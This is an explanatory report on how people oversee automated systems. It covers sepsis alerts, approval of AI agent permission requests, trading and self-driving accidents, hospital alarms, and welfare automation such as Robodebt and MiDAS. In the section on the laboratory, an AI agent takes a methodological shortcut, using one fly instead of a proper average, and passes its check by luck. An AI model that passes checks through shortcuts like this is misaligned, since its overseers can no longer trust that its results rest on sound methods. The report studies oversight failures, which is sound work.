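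Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. When the alert threshold was set to detect 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of alerted patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The threshold needed to do this ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

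The 60% figure also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was ready, because Epic advises against using the score for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alert would have given warning in about 42% of cases there, even at the sensitive setting.

How accurate a sepsis alert appears depends on whether it is scored per hospital stay or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the second version, found a precision of 14.5% per stay but only about 4% per prediction, so nurses who receive every alert see some 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for several hours, which reduces the number of alerts but does not make any single alert more accurate.

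By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first. Some may have good reason to keep the first version, since its AUC reached 0.84 at one of the four systems. A hospital that has never tested the model on its own patients cannot know whether it performs that well for them. Neither of Wong's sepsis studies measured whether the alerts saved lives.

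### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI agents that browse the web or write code can do far more than a drug warning, but their permission requests to users produce a similar kind of record. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, says that when OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, the company said the agent would ask permission before "actions of consequence". A developer can count how often users approve these requests, and a very high approval rate looks like evidence that nobody reads them.

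That does not follow. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 would do harm, and two users each approve 98% of them.

| User | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every request | 0 of 980 | 20 of 20 | 98% | 100% |
| Refuses 20 requests at random | about 19.6 of 980 | about 0.4 of 20 | 98% | 2% |

The approval rate does set a ceiling on the catch rate if the developer also knows how many requests are harmful:

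catch rate ≤ (1 − approval rate) / share of requests that are harmful

If 5% of requests are harmful and users refuse only 2% of all requests, they catch at most 40% of the harmful ones. If only 1% are harmful, users with the same refusal rate could be catching all of them. To find out what share they actually catch, a developer would have to plant harmful requests in a safe test environment or review a sample of approvals afterwards.

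Even an attentive user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve an agent's action. Passi and Singh observe that developers find it easier to add a confirmation prompt than to give a usable account of what the agent has done. A user who sees only the name of a file to delete can read the request carefully and still approve a mistake.

### What staff and managers report

In a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer, described in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, 230 US bank professionals chose the human factor that posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias, where reviewers stop paying attention, came first with 34%, ahead of misaligned incentives (27%), a skills gap (21%) and the use of unapproved AI tools (17%). Because respondents chose only one answer, the 34% doesn't measure how many think automation bias is a problem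 or have seen it at work. Someone who chose incentives may have had the same lapse in mind, since a reviewer paid to work fast has good reason to accept whatever the system produces.

Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at a bank in Connecticut, told American Banker that output had become so good that he could "see where verification doesn't happen like it should". Patrick Hall of George Washington University blamed boredom, saying that reviewers who find nothing wrong day after day stop paying attention, especially if the work feels unimportant. His example of the opposite problem was an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them. A bank that reports only the three minutes will overstate its savings, and its managers may then press reviewers to work faster.

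These are informed opinions that fit the experiments on rare errors, but nobody in the article measured how much checking bank staff do. Survey answers from staff would be hard to interpret because people differ on what counts as a check. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants nearly always did some checking of their own. If a survey had asked whether they used the agent's work unchecked, most could honestly have answered no, including many who missed a defect.

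Self-reports of fatigue are also hard to interpret. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses in five units of a German university hospital between January and March 2024. Nurses who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. A few shifts may be enough to cause alarm fatigue, or the most affected nurses may have cut their hours or left. The survey may also have been too small to detect a real difference.

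A log can record a justified override as neglect. Surveys have a different problem, since they can record a useless check as diligence. Researchers can compare the two by collecting both from the same people. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues gave nurses in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns a questionnaire and filmed how they responded to critical alarms.

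### Auditing, live monitoring and steering in a laboratory

Passi and Singh spent time with a team of biologists and computer scientists who test AI agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. They compare three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it while it runs, and steering it with instructions and limits beforehand. Their detailed cases come from one laboratory, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often.

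In the auditing case, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group instead of calculating an average for each fly and then averaging across the group. By luck, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The team found the shortcut only when they examined the agent's steps. A benefit agency could make the same mistake if it tested a new rule on a few typical claimants for whom a wrong calculation happened to give the right debt.

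Examining a system's steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them at an ordinary speed would take half an hour. A fixed rule should be much easier to audit, because it follows the same few steps in every case and an auditor needs to understand them only once.

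The monitoring case involved a check that took less effort. An agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate; if they did not, something had gone wrong. But the plot could not reveal every error. The work used one programming language that numbers items from zero and another that numbers them from one. An agent that overlooked this difference would attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the plot would still look plausible. A benefit system that matched each claimant's earnings to the wrong month could also produce plausible records.

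This case is weaker evidence about live monitoring than its place in the report suggests, because the team ran the agents under set conditions and looked at the results afterwards instead of watching continuously. The plot is a good example of what a supervisor might look at, but the case can't show whether a supervisor would keep looking or stop the agent in time.

The team argued about how much to tell the agent when steering it. Short instructions left it to guess the method, while long ones risked doing the scientific work for it. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but was more expensive to run with long ones. Someone who writes a fixed rule has to settle the whole method in advance, so nearly all the steering happens before the first case. If that person misunderstands the law, every later decision will be wrong in the same way.

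Passi and Singh conclude that organisations should not leave oversight to the individual user. They want employers to specify who can halt an agent, demand its records or contest its output, and to treat oversight as part of the job and set aside time for it. The cases support the need for time and expertise better than any particular division of authority, because the laboratory's researchers already had the authority to reject the agent's output.

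### Why incident databases cannot give a rate

The US Food and Drug Administration catalogued 566 deaths linked to ignored alarms between 2005 and 2008. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recorded 80 alarm-related deaths and 13 serious injuries over a few years. The sevenfold difference in deaths between these incident databases may have more to do with who reports to each organisation, and what they report, than with the safety of alarms.

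An event enters a database only if someone notices the harm, connects it with the system and sends a report. Many of the failures in this section would go unrecorded because no one would notice the harm. A patient with undetected sepsis may appear to have died of the original illness, and the fruit-fly shortcut did no visible harm because the answer was right. Passi and Singh want organisations to define incidents in advance and to include cases where a system got its result by an unacceptable method. A database built from news stories would have a different bias, towards large or unusual failures over small errors repeated thousands of times.

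Even with a complete list of deaths, researchers could not calculate a rate without knowing how many patients were monitored or how many alarms were raised over the same period. The five San Francisco units alone produced 381,560 audible alarms in a month, and nobody has a matching national total for 2005 to 2008. Trends are also hard to interpret. If reports rose after the Joint Commission's 2013 warning about alarm safety, hospitals might have become more dangerous or only more willing to report.

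Some records list an oversight failure as a cause. Drew and colleagues describe a case, made public in 2010, in which a patient died in a US hospital despite repeated low-heart-rate alarms. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services found that alarm fatigue had contributed, based on evidence that nurses did not recall hearing the alarms. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but so could nurses being too far away to hear the alarms or someone having turned the volume down. A label such as "ignored alarm" covers all of these causes, though each needs a different fix.

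## Accident reports of harm within minutes or hours

After a serious failure, official investigators can collect logs and interview staff, so they can often find out whether someone ignored a warning or never received it. Four such investigations cover faults that caused harm within seconds or minutes at a US broker, a London trading desk and a Hong Kong hospital, and in a self-driving test car in Arizona.

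Accident reports leave out cases in which an employee reads an odd message and fixes the fault in time, and they have no control group. A regulator's statement that a second check could have prevented a loss is usually a judgement rather than a test result. Hindsight makes that judgement tempting, because investigators know which messages mattered and the staff did not know this at the time.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

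Until 2003 Knight used a feature of its order router called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped sending orders once it had filled the customer's order. Knight then left the unused feature on its servers, and in 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, flagged orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg, which now had no way to stop.

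Between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Orders for early trading had triggered the emails. The SEC found that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and that staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Staff therefore had 89 minutes to prevent the loss, but even a careful reader might not have understood the emails. The SEC order gives no count of similar messages on ordinary days, so it is unknown how often such emails signaled a real problem. The word "disabled" might also have sounded reassuring, because Knight had stopped using the feature nine years earlier.

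Once trading began, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen raised no alerts, did not display the account's limit, and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology staff searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then started Power Peg as well.

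The account had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop orders. By the end, the firm held about 6.65 billion dollars of unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. The total grew by an average of 148 million dollars a minute, and Knight lost about 7 cents on each dollar. Those averages give a rough idea of what an earlier stop would have saved:

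| When the orders stop | Unwanted position | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the 2-million-dollar limit, after about 1 second | $2 million | $140,000 |
| At a looser limit of 100 million dollars, after about 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| By hand, after 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| After 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The position probably grew more slowly before the failed repair, so the early limits might have taken longer to trigger. The losses in the first three rows may be too high, because a smaller position is easier to sell without moving the price. Neither point changes the conclusion that an automatic limit would have prevented nearly all the loss.

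Knight already had such a control for some strategies of one trading group, which shut down automatically when losses passed a limit. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when another desk mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send erroneous orders. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on market access.

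### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had many more automatic controls than Knight, and they stopped most of a much larger mistake. On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth 58 million dollars. The order system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth 444 billion dollars, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

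The trader checked the size in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, and the software used minus one as the price. The field therefore showed minus 58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 8:56 a single pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible, and reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override every "soft" warning at once, without scrolling, and chose to override. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the one warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price data, it showed only that the total could not be found.

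The number of warnings does not fully explain the error, however. The next box was a short message that clearly showed the number of orders still in the basket and their total value, about 196 billion dollars, but the trader clicked "OK".

Automatic blocks worked much better. Hard blocks, which traders could not override, had already removed orders worth 248 billion dollars. The trading system rejected another 7 billion because of missing data and closed markets, and suspended 163 billion after trading had begun. It was also designed to spread the sale over the day. Citigroup sold 1.4 billion dollars of shares, about 0.3% of the mistaken basket, and lost 48 million dollars. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, so other investors may have lost money too.

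One more block, a hard limit on the value of a whole basket, would have prevented all of this. The equivalent desk in New York had had such a limit since 2013, and in 2022 it was 4 billion dollars. The mistaken basket was 111 times that size. London had no such limit until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the error. It did have a control that suspended trading in a stock when its price moved too far, but staff had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

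The people assigned to watch for errors did almost nothing to stop the trade. The desk that normally monitored these orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48. The covering desk received 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds and did not escalate them. Its staff were calling other trading desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trade was over, and followed up four hours later.

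The trader discovered the mistake at 9:07, while checking that a colleague had recorded a different trade correctly, and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30 after several attempts. If the loss built up evenly over the 14 minutes of trading, those last three and a half minutes cost about 12 million dollars. A quick way to cancel the orders would have saved much of that, even if no one had noticed the mistake sooner.

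The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. In May 2018, a desk lost $2.7 million, partly because staff worked through alerts in sequence without ranking them by trade size. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million in 2024.

### A test car in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber had modified for testing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A self-driving car is much more capable than an order router, since it plans a route through traffic, but this crash depended heavily on a few fixed rules about braking and on a driver whose job was to take over when the system failed.

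According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's data showed that it detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

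The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres, and it gave the driver no warning during the wait. After the wait, the car could not avoid the crash within Uber's limits on braking, and for that situation Uber had programmed the software to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

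A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the one-second wait would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 miles per hour, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been between 20 and 25 miles per hour by the same estimate.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving system was on, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes were not designed to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car's braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However,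 tests by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels a third of a mile in that time. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

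The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She went 26 seconds without looking at the road, which is not a sensible way to divide attention, so Moray and Inagaki's objection that a person can miss a fault while dividing attention sensibly hardly applies. How much the automation contributed is less clear. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which may have convinced her that the car did not need watching, but some people also use their phones while driving ordinary cars.

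Uber could have discovered the habit, since a camera in the car recorded the driver. Managers rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 drivers who had broken the phone policy, but with so few checks, that number is a poor measure of how common phone use was. The driver in the crash had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car, which allowed it to test more cars.

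After the crash, Uber restored the second employee and installed a camera system that alerts the driver and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on and removed the one-second wait. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour, so the result may not hold at 45.

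Uber's drivers could also record the failures they caught by pressing an icon on a tablet after taking control, which marked the event as "Critical". Counting those marks per mile and checking them against the video would have shown how often drivers needed to take over.

### Hong Kong Children's Hospital, March 2026

A bedside monitor can detect that a patient's heart has stopped, but someone has to come and restart it. In March 2026, a six-year-old boy with a rare disease was on a ventilator in intensive care, the day after a procedure under general anaesthetic. The monitor's records showed that his heart stopped at 7:20 in the morning. A nurse found him in cardiac arrest at 7:29, with a connector detached from his breathing tube. Staff reconnected it and restored his circulation at 7:36 (Hospital Authority, *Hong Kong Children's Hospital announces an incident involving a patient*, 2026).

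The boy later had seizures, although the first neurological tests found no abnormality. He was still in intensive care in a serious condition on 26 June, when the hospital published a summary of its investigation (Hospital Authority, *Hong Kong Children's Hospital announces root cause analysis report*, 2026).

The investigators found that the boy's nurse had gone to check medication out of earshot of the alarms, without handing him over to a colleague. They also found gaps in the unit's standards for alarm volume and its arrangements for nurses to cover for each other, and said the hospital had not addressed alarm fatigue among staff.

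Alarm fatigue could explain why colleagues closer to the bed did nothing, if they heard an alarm, but not why a nurse who was out of earshot failed to respond. The summary leaves out which alarms sounded, how loud they were and who was within range, so readers cannot judge from it how much alarm fatigue contributed.

A similar accident had happened two years earlier at Kwong Wah Hospital, another public hospital in Hong Kong. In February 2024 staff found a 51-year-old man without a pulse in an isolation room, with his ventilator tubes detached, 45 minutes after they had last left the room. The Hospital Authority's *Kwong Wah Hospital announces root cause analysis report of previous sentinel event* (2024) concluded that staff outside could not see or hear the alarms when the room's double doors were closed. The bedside monitor had also lost its connection to the central monitor, so even a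 nurse watching the central screen would not have seen the patient's current readings. The central monitor was also a considerable distance from the nurses' station.

The investigators at Kwong Wah recommended amplifying or upgrading the alarms. Those at the children's hospital recommended formal handovers, earlier assessment of patients after a shift change, regular checks that alarms are audible, and training in teamwork and alarm response. Handovers and audibility checks address the lapse directly. Training seems a weaker remedy for alarm fatigue than reducing needless alarms, as hospitals did in the trials of alarm redesign.

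The recommendations for the children's hospital don't include automatically paging a second nurse when nobody responds to an alarm. If the software had paged someone after 30 seconds, and that person had needed another minute to reach the bed, help would have arrived after a minute and a half instead of nine minutes.

### When only an automatic stop is fast enough

The four cases involve different lapses and left people very different amounts of time to act.

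| Case | Main lapses | Time available to people | Automatic action that could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Not looking at the emails, then not stopping the router | 89 minutes before the loss began, then 45 minutes as it grew | A position limit that blocks orders |
| Citigroup | Trader did not notice the size, and covering desk did not act on alerts | The time taken to read two pop-ups, then 14 minutes of trading | A limit on the whole basket |
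| Tempe | Driver did not look at the road, and managers rarely looked at the videos | 2 to 4 seconds | Emergency braking |
| Hong Kong | Nurse out of earshot, and perhaps colleagues who did not act | 9 minutes before anyone found the boy | A page to a second nurse |

Faster human attention could have reduced the harm in every case, but it would have been a poor main defence in three of them. Knight would still have lost about 51 million dollars if someone had stopped the router after five minutes. At Citigroup, the trader looked at the wrong figure and then missed the right one. The Tempe driver had enough time only if she was already watching the road. Only the Hong Kong case needed a person to carry out the rescue, and automation could have helped there by finding someone to do it.

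An automatic stop will sometimes interrupt a system that is working properly. For a broker, the business lost this way is usually small compared with the loss a stop could prevent. If each mistaken halt had cost Knight a hypothetical $100,000 in lost business, the firm could have had one every trading day for 18 years before the halts cost as much as its 2012 failure. Most firms will never have a failure that large, but a limit set well above normal trading should also cause far fewer halts than one a day.

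A car that stops by mistake can cause an accident. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute these rear-end collisions to sudden braking, but they gave Uber reason to worry about braking for false alarms. Uber's mistake was to make the braking less sensitive while relying on a single driver it hardly supervised.

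Where stopping a system is safe and causes little disruption, staff should be able to stop it before they understand the fault. Knight's staff tried to diagnose the problem while the router was losing about $10 million a minute. Slow administrative errors can leave staff time to diagnose them, although a benefit agency could also suspend its debt notices while it investigates.

Automatic limits also need human oversight, but it can be much slower. Knight had a limit that could not stop anything, and Citigroup had one that nobody had reviewed for two years. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders at Citigroup had changed another control, on maximum order value, 985 times in about a year without the required approval. It also criticised the firm for testing each trading system separately and never following a trade through all of them. A test with an implausibly large basket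 could have exposed the missing limit at a time when nobody had to react within seconds.

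## Inquiries and audits of harm over months or years

Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to stop a faulty router, but the agencies in the next four cases had months or years to stop their systems, which used simple rules to pay public benefits or claim them back. An employee could have found most of the errors by comparing a few files with the law. In at least three of the cases, somebody pointed out the problem early and the agency carried on.

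### Robodebt in Australia, 2015 to 2019

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

The debts were based on income averaging. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office supplied their income for the year. The software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights and treated the average as what the person had earned in each one. If the average was higher than the reported earnings, the difference became the basis of a debt. This method assumes stable earnings all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that this is unlikely for people without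 standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

An invented example shows how the false debt arises. A benefit pays 550 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 150. A woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight from July to December and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims the benefit from January to June, and truthfully reports no earnings. Her income for the tax year is 26,000 dollars, an average of 1,000 a fortnight.

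| January to June | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $550 | $125 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $550 | $550 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,525 |

Suppose her neighbour also earned 26,000 dollars, but all of it between January and June, while claiming the full benefit and reporting no income. He was entitled to none of the 7,150 dollars he received. Averaging produces a debt of 5,525 dollars for both of them, because their annual incomes are the same. Distinguishing the honest claimant from the dishonest one requires records of when each of them worked.

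A mismatch with the tax data was therefore a fair reason to open a file, but it did not prove a debt. In earlier compliance work, staff could look for proof, for example by asking an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find it. The scheme went back to the financial year 2010–11, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. This meant that some people needed payslips from about five years earlier, and the average stood if they could not provide them. The commission described the automation as a set of business rules that could not depart from defined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

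Robodebt's use of income averaging drew early warnings. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions, was not satisfied with debts based on averaging in 431 cases (79%) going back to 2016, and accepted averaging in the other 114. In 2017 the tribunal ruled that such debts could not be legally enforced. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, also warned about averaging that year. He recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he could hardly believe officials had used it.

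The manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read the 2017 ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports her explanation that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, and that she had a branch of 40. That is 325 decisions per person, or between one and two per working day, which would have been a heavy load on top of other duties. But the branch did not need to read every decision closely. If someone had recorded in a spreadsheet why the department lost each case, averaging would have stood out within months.

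In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, 52 months after the scheme began and about three years after the first tribunal defeats. The same month, in a case brought by a recipient named Deanna Amato, the Federal Court ordered by consent that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* puts the sum "recovered" under Robodebt at A$1.76 billion, but also says a 2020 settlement included refunds of about A$720 million. The larger figure is probably what the government demanded, and it seems to have collected less than half of that. The 2020 settlement also covered A$400 million in unlawful demands and added A$112 million in compensation. In 2025, after the royal commission had uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. A judge approved this in June 2026 for about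 125,000 claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), which works out at A$3,800 each on average.

Both outlets give a total cost of about A$2.4 billion, which is close to the sum of the A$1.76 billion in debts, the A$112 million, and the A$548.5 million cost of the latest settlement, including legal and other expenses. If the total was calculated this way, it includes debts the government cancelled as well as money it paid out. It does not include other harm. According to TRT World, the commission found that the scheme had contributed to at least three suicides.

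### Fraud findings in Michigan, 2013 to 2015

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went further than Australia and let software decide who had committed fraud. The $47 million system, MiDAS, also decided who qualified for benefits. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that some wrongly accused people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

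Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two records does not prove. An employee who called the claimant might have found a typing error or a late form from an employer. MiDAS ran for almost two years without active human oversight. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a fault in importing data also meant that it often accused people based on incomplete information.

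The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, applies to only some of the 53,633 cases. The state had reviewed part of them by December 2016, and the rate covers determinations the computer made (Associated Press, 2017). In May 2017 the agency was reviewing about 28,000 more cases. It had reversed 47.5% of those it reviewed that year and confirmed the rest, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

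If the same share of all 28,000 findings was wrong, the later batch would add about 13,300 false findings to the 20,000 or more from the earlier review, and roughly six in ten of the original findings would have been false. The later batch may have had a lower error rate because staff took some part in those cases. Even so, human review is a weak check if nearly half of the people in a batch are wrongly accused.

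Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, a strong sign that the system was faulty. But the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified the people it accused, so many could not appeal in time. These people lost the chance to defend themselves, and the agency missed appeals that would have revealed the fault.

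In autumn 2015, about two years after the system started, the agency promised that employees would double-check the findings. The 93% figure became public more than a year later. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million, less than half of what the software cost, to settle *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action over money the agency had seized.

### Survivor benefits in the United States

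The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) makes monthly payments to survivors of veterans whose deaths were connected to their military service. Its software can grant a claim without human involvement. It extracts data from the death certificate and the application, applies fixed rules, writes the decision and the letter, and authorises the payment. It sends staff any claim it cannot grant. When staff handle a claim, one person gathers the evidence and another decides the case, so automation removed at least two chances to notice a mistake.

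The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers the 12 months to August 2024. Its main finding is an estimate that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect. The auditors read 160 decisions, half of them for deaths linked to high blood pressure, and projected the results to the rest.

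| Problem | Found in the sample of 160 | Estimate for all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision did not list the evidence properly | 160 | 8,119 |
| Letter left out findings in the survivor's favour | 145 | 7,166 |
| Internal summary sheet in the wrong order | 134 | 6,493 |
| Wrong payment | 9 | 418 |

Most of the defects cost nobody any money, and the auditors found that the evidence usually supported the award. The omitted findings matter mainly for later decisions, because a fact the VA has accepted in a survivor's favour normally binds later decision-makers, and a survivor who doesn't know about it may fail to rely on it. A sheet in the wrong order matters much less. The lack of a long written explanation was another common defect until March 2025, when the VA deleted the requirement, which staff who decided claims by hand had often ignored too.

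The sample contained only nine wrong payments, so the auditors could not estimate the total number precisely. The likely range is 124 to 713. They therefore published a cautious minimum of 190 decisions and 2.7 million dollars. Their central estimates, in an appendix, are 418 decisions, or about 5%, and 6.7 million dollars. These amounts include both underpayments and overpayments.

*A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a case in which the system took two days to approve payments totaling $22,692. The veteran had a service-connected diagnosis of hypertension, or high blood pressure, but the death certificate listed pulmonary hypertension, a different condition that affects the arteries of the lungs. The rule may have matched only the shared word. A medical opinion could have established whether the two conditions were linked, but the system approved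 the payments without one.

Some press coverage went beyond the evidence. WHQR's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* treats the 8,100 decisions as cases the auditors had reviewed, and its headline describes defective letters as ruined claims. Both articles also suggest that claims may have been wrongly denied. The audit could not have found any wrongful denials, because it sampled only grants and the system refers doubtful claims to staff instead of rejecting them. The auditors also did not review a matching sample of manual decisions, so the audit does not show whether staff would have made fewer wrong awards.

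An analyst had reported the missing evidence lists in April 2020 through the VA's system for tracking software defects. The office in charge decided that the letter and the decision together listed enough evidence, and closed the report the same month. Its staff accepted the auditors' findings about the lists in March 2025. The auditors found similar errors in 20 more decisions from autumn 2025. The VA still maintains that its automated decisions comply with the law, but it planned to correct the letters by the end of October 2026.

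The office used a checklist to review samples of automated decisions. Reviewers checked whether the software had read the documents correctly, followed its rules and reached the right outcome, but not whether the letter contained what the law requires. The department defended using a separate checklist by saying that manual reviews look for variation between people, which software does not have. That is true, and it makes a legal check easier. All 160 sampled decisions had the evidence defect, so a reviewer who compared any one of them with the law would have found it. Wrong awards are harder to find, but at an error rate of 5%, a random sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one.

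### Suspended payments in New Zealand, 2026

In March 2026 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development began annual checks on people who receive certain payments, under a law passed the year before. It expected to check about 330,000 people a year. Clients had to confirm their circumstances, and the ministry suspended the payment if it had no completed response by the deadline. The bill's explanatory note said that automated decisions would free frontline staff, according to News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026).

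Two separate things went wrong, as the Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) describes.

| | Drafting error | Processing backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The law did not exempt pensioners' Winter Energy Payment, which helps with heating bills | Staff could not process returned forms before the deadline |
| Clients affected | 16,270 | 2,460 on a main benefit and 11,990 with supplementary payments |
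| Money | Up to NZ$468 per household | About NZ$2.5 million in arrears |

The figure of more than 30,000 wrongly suspended payments is the sum of the three client counts. The groups overlap, as Waatea News' *MSD knew within two days* notes, so the number of people affected is lower. Tom Evison, an 84-year-old pensioner, was in two of the groups. He handed in his documents a week before the deadline but still lost his winter payment and disability allowance, according to Otago Daily Times' *Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up*. His fortnightly income fell by about 200 dollars until the ministry repaid him the following week.

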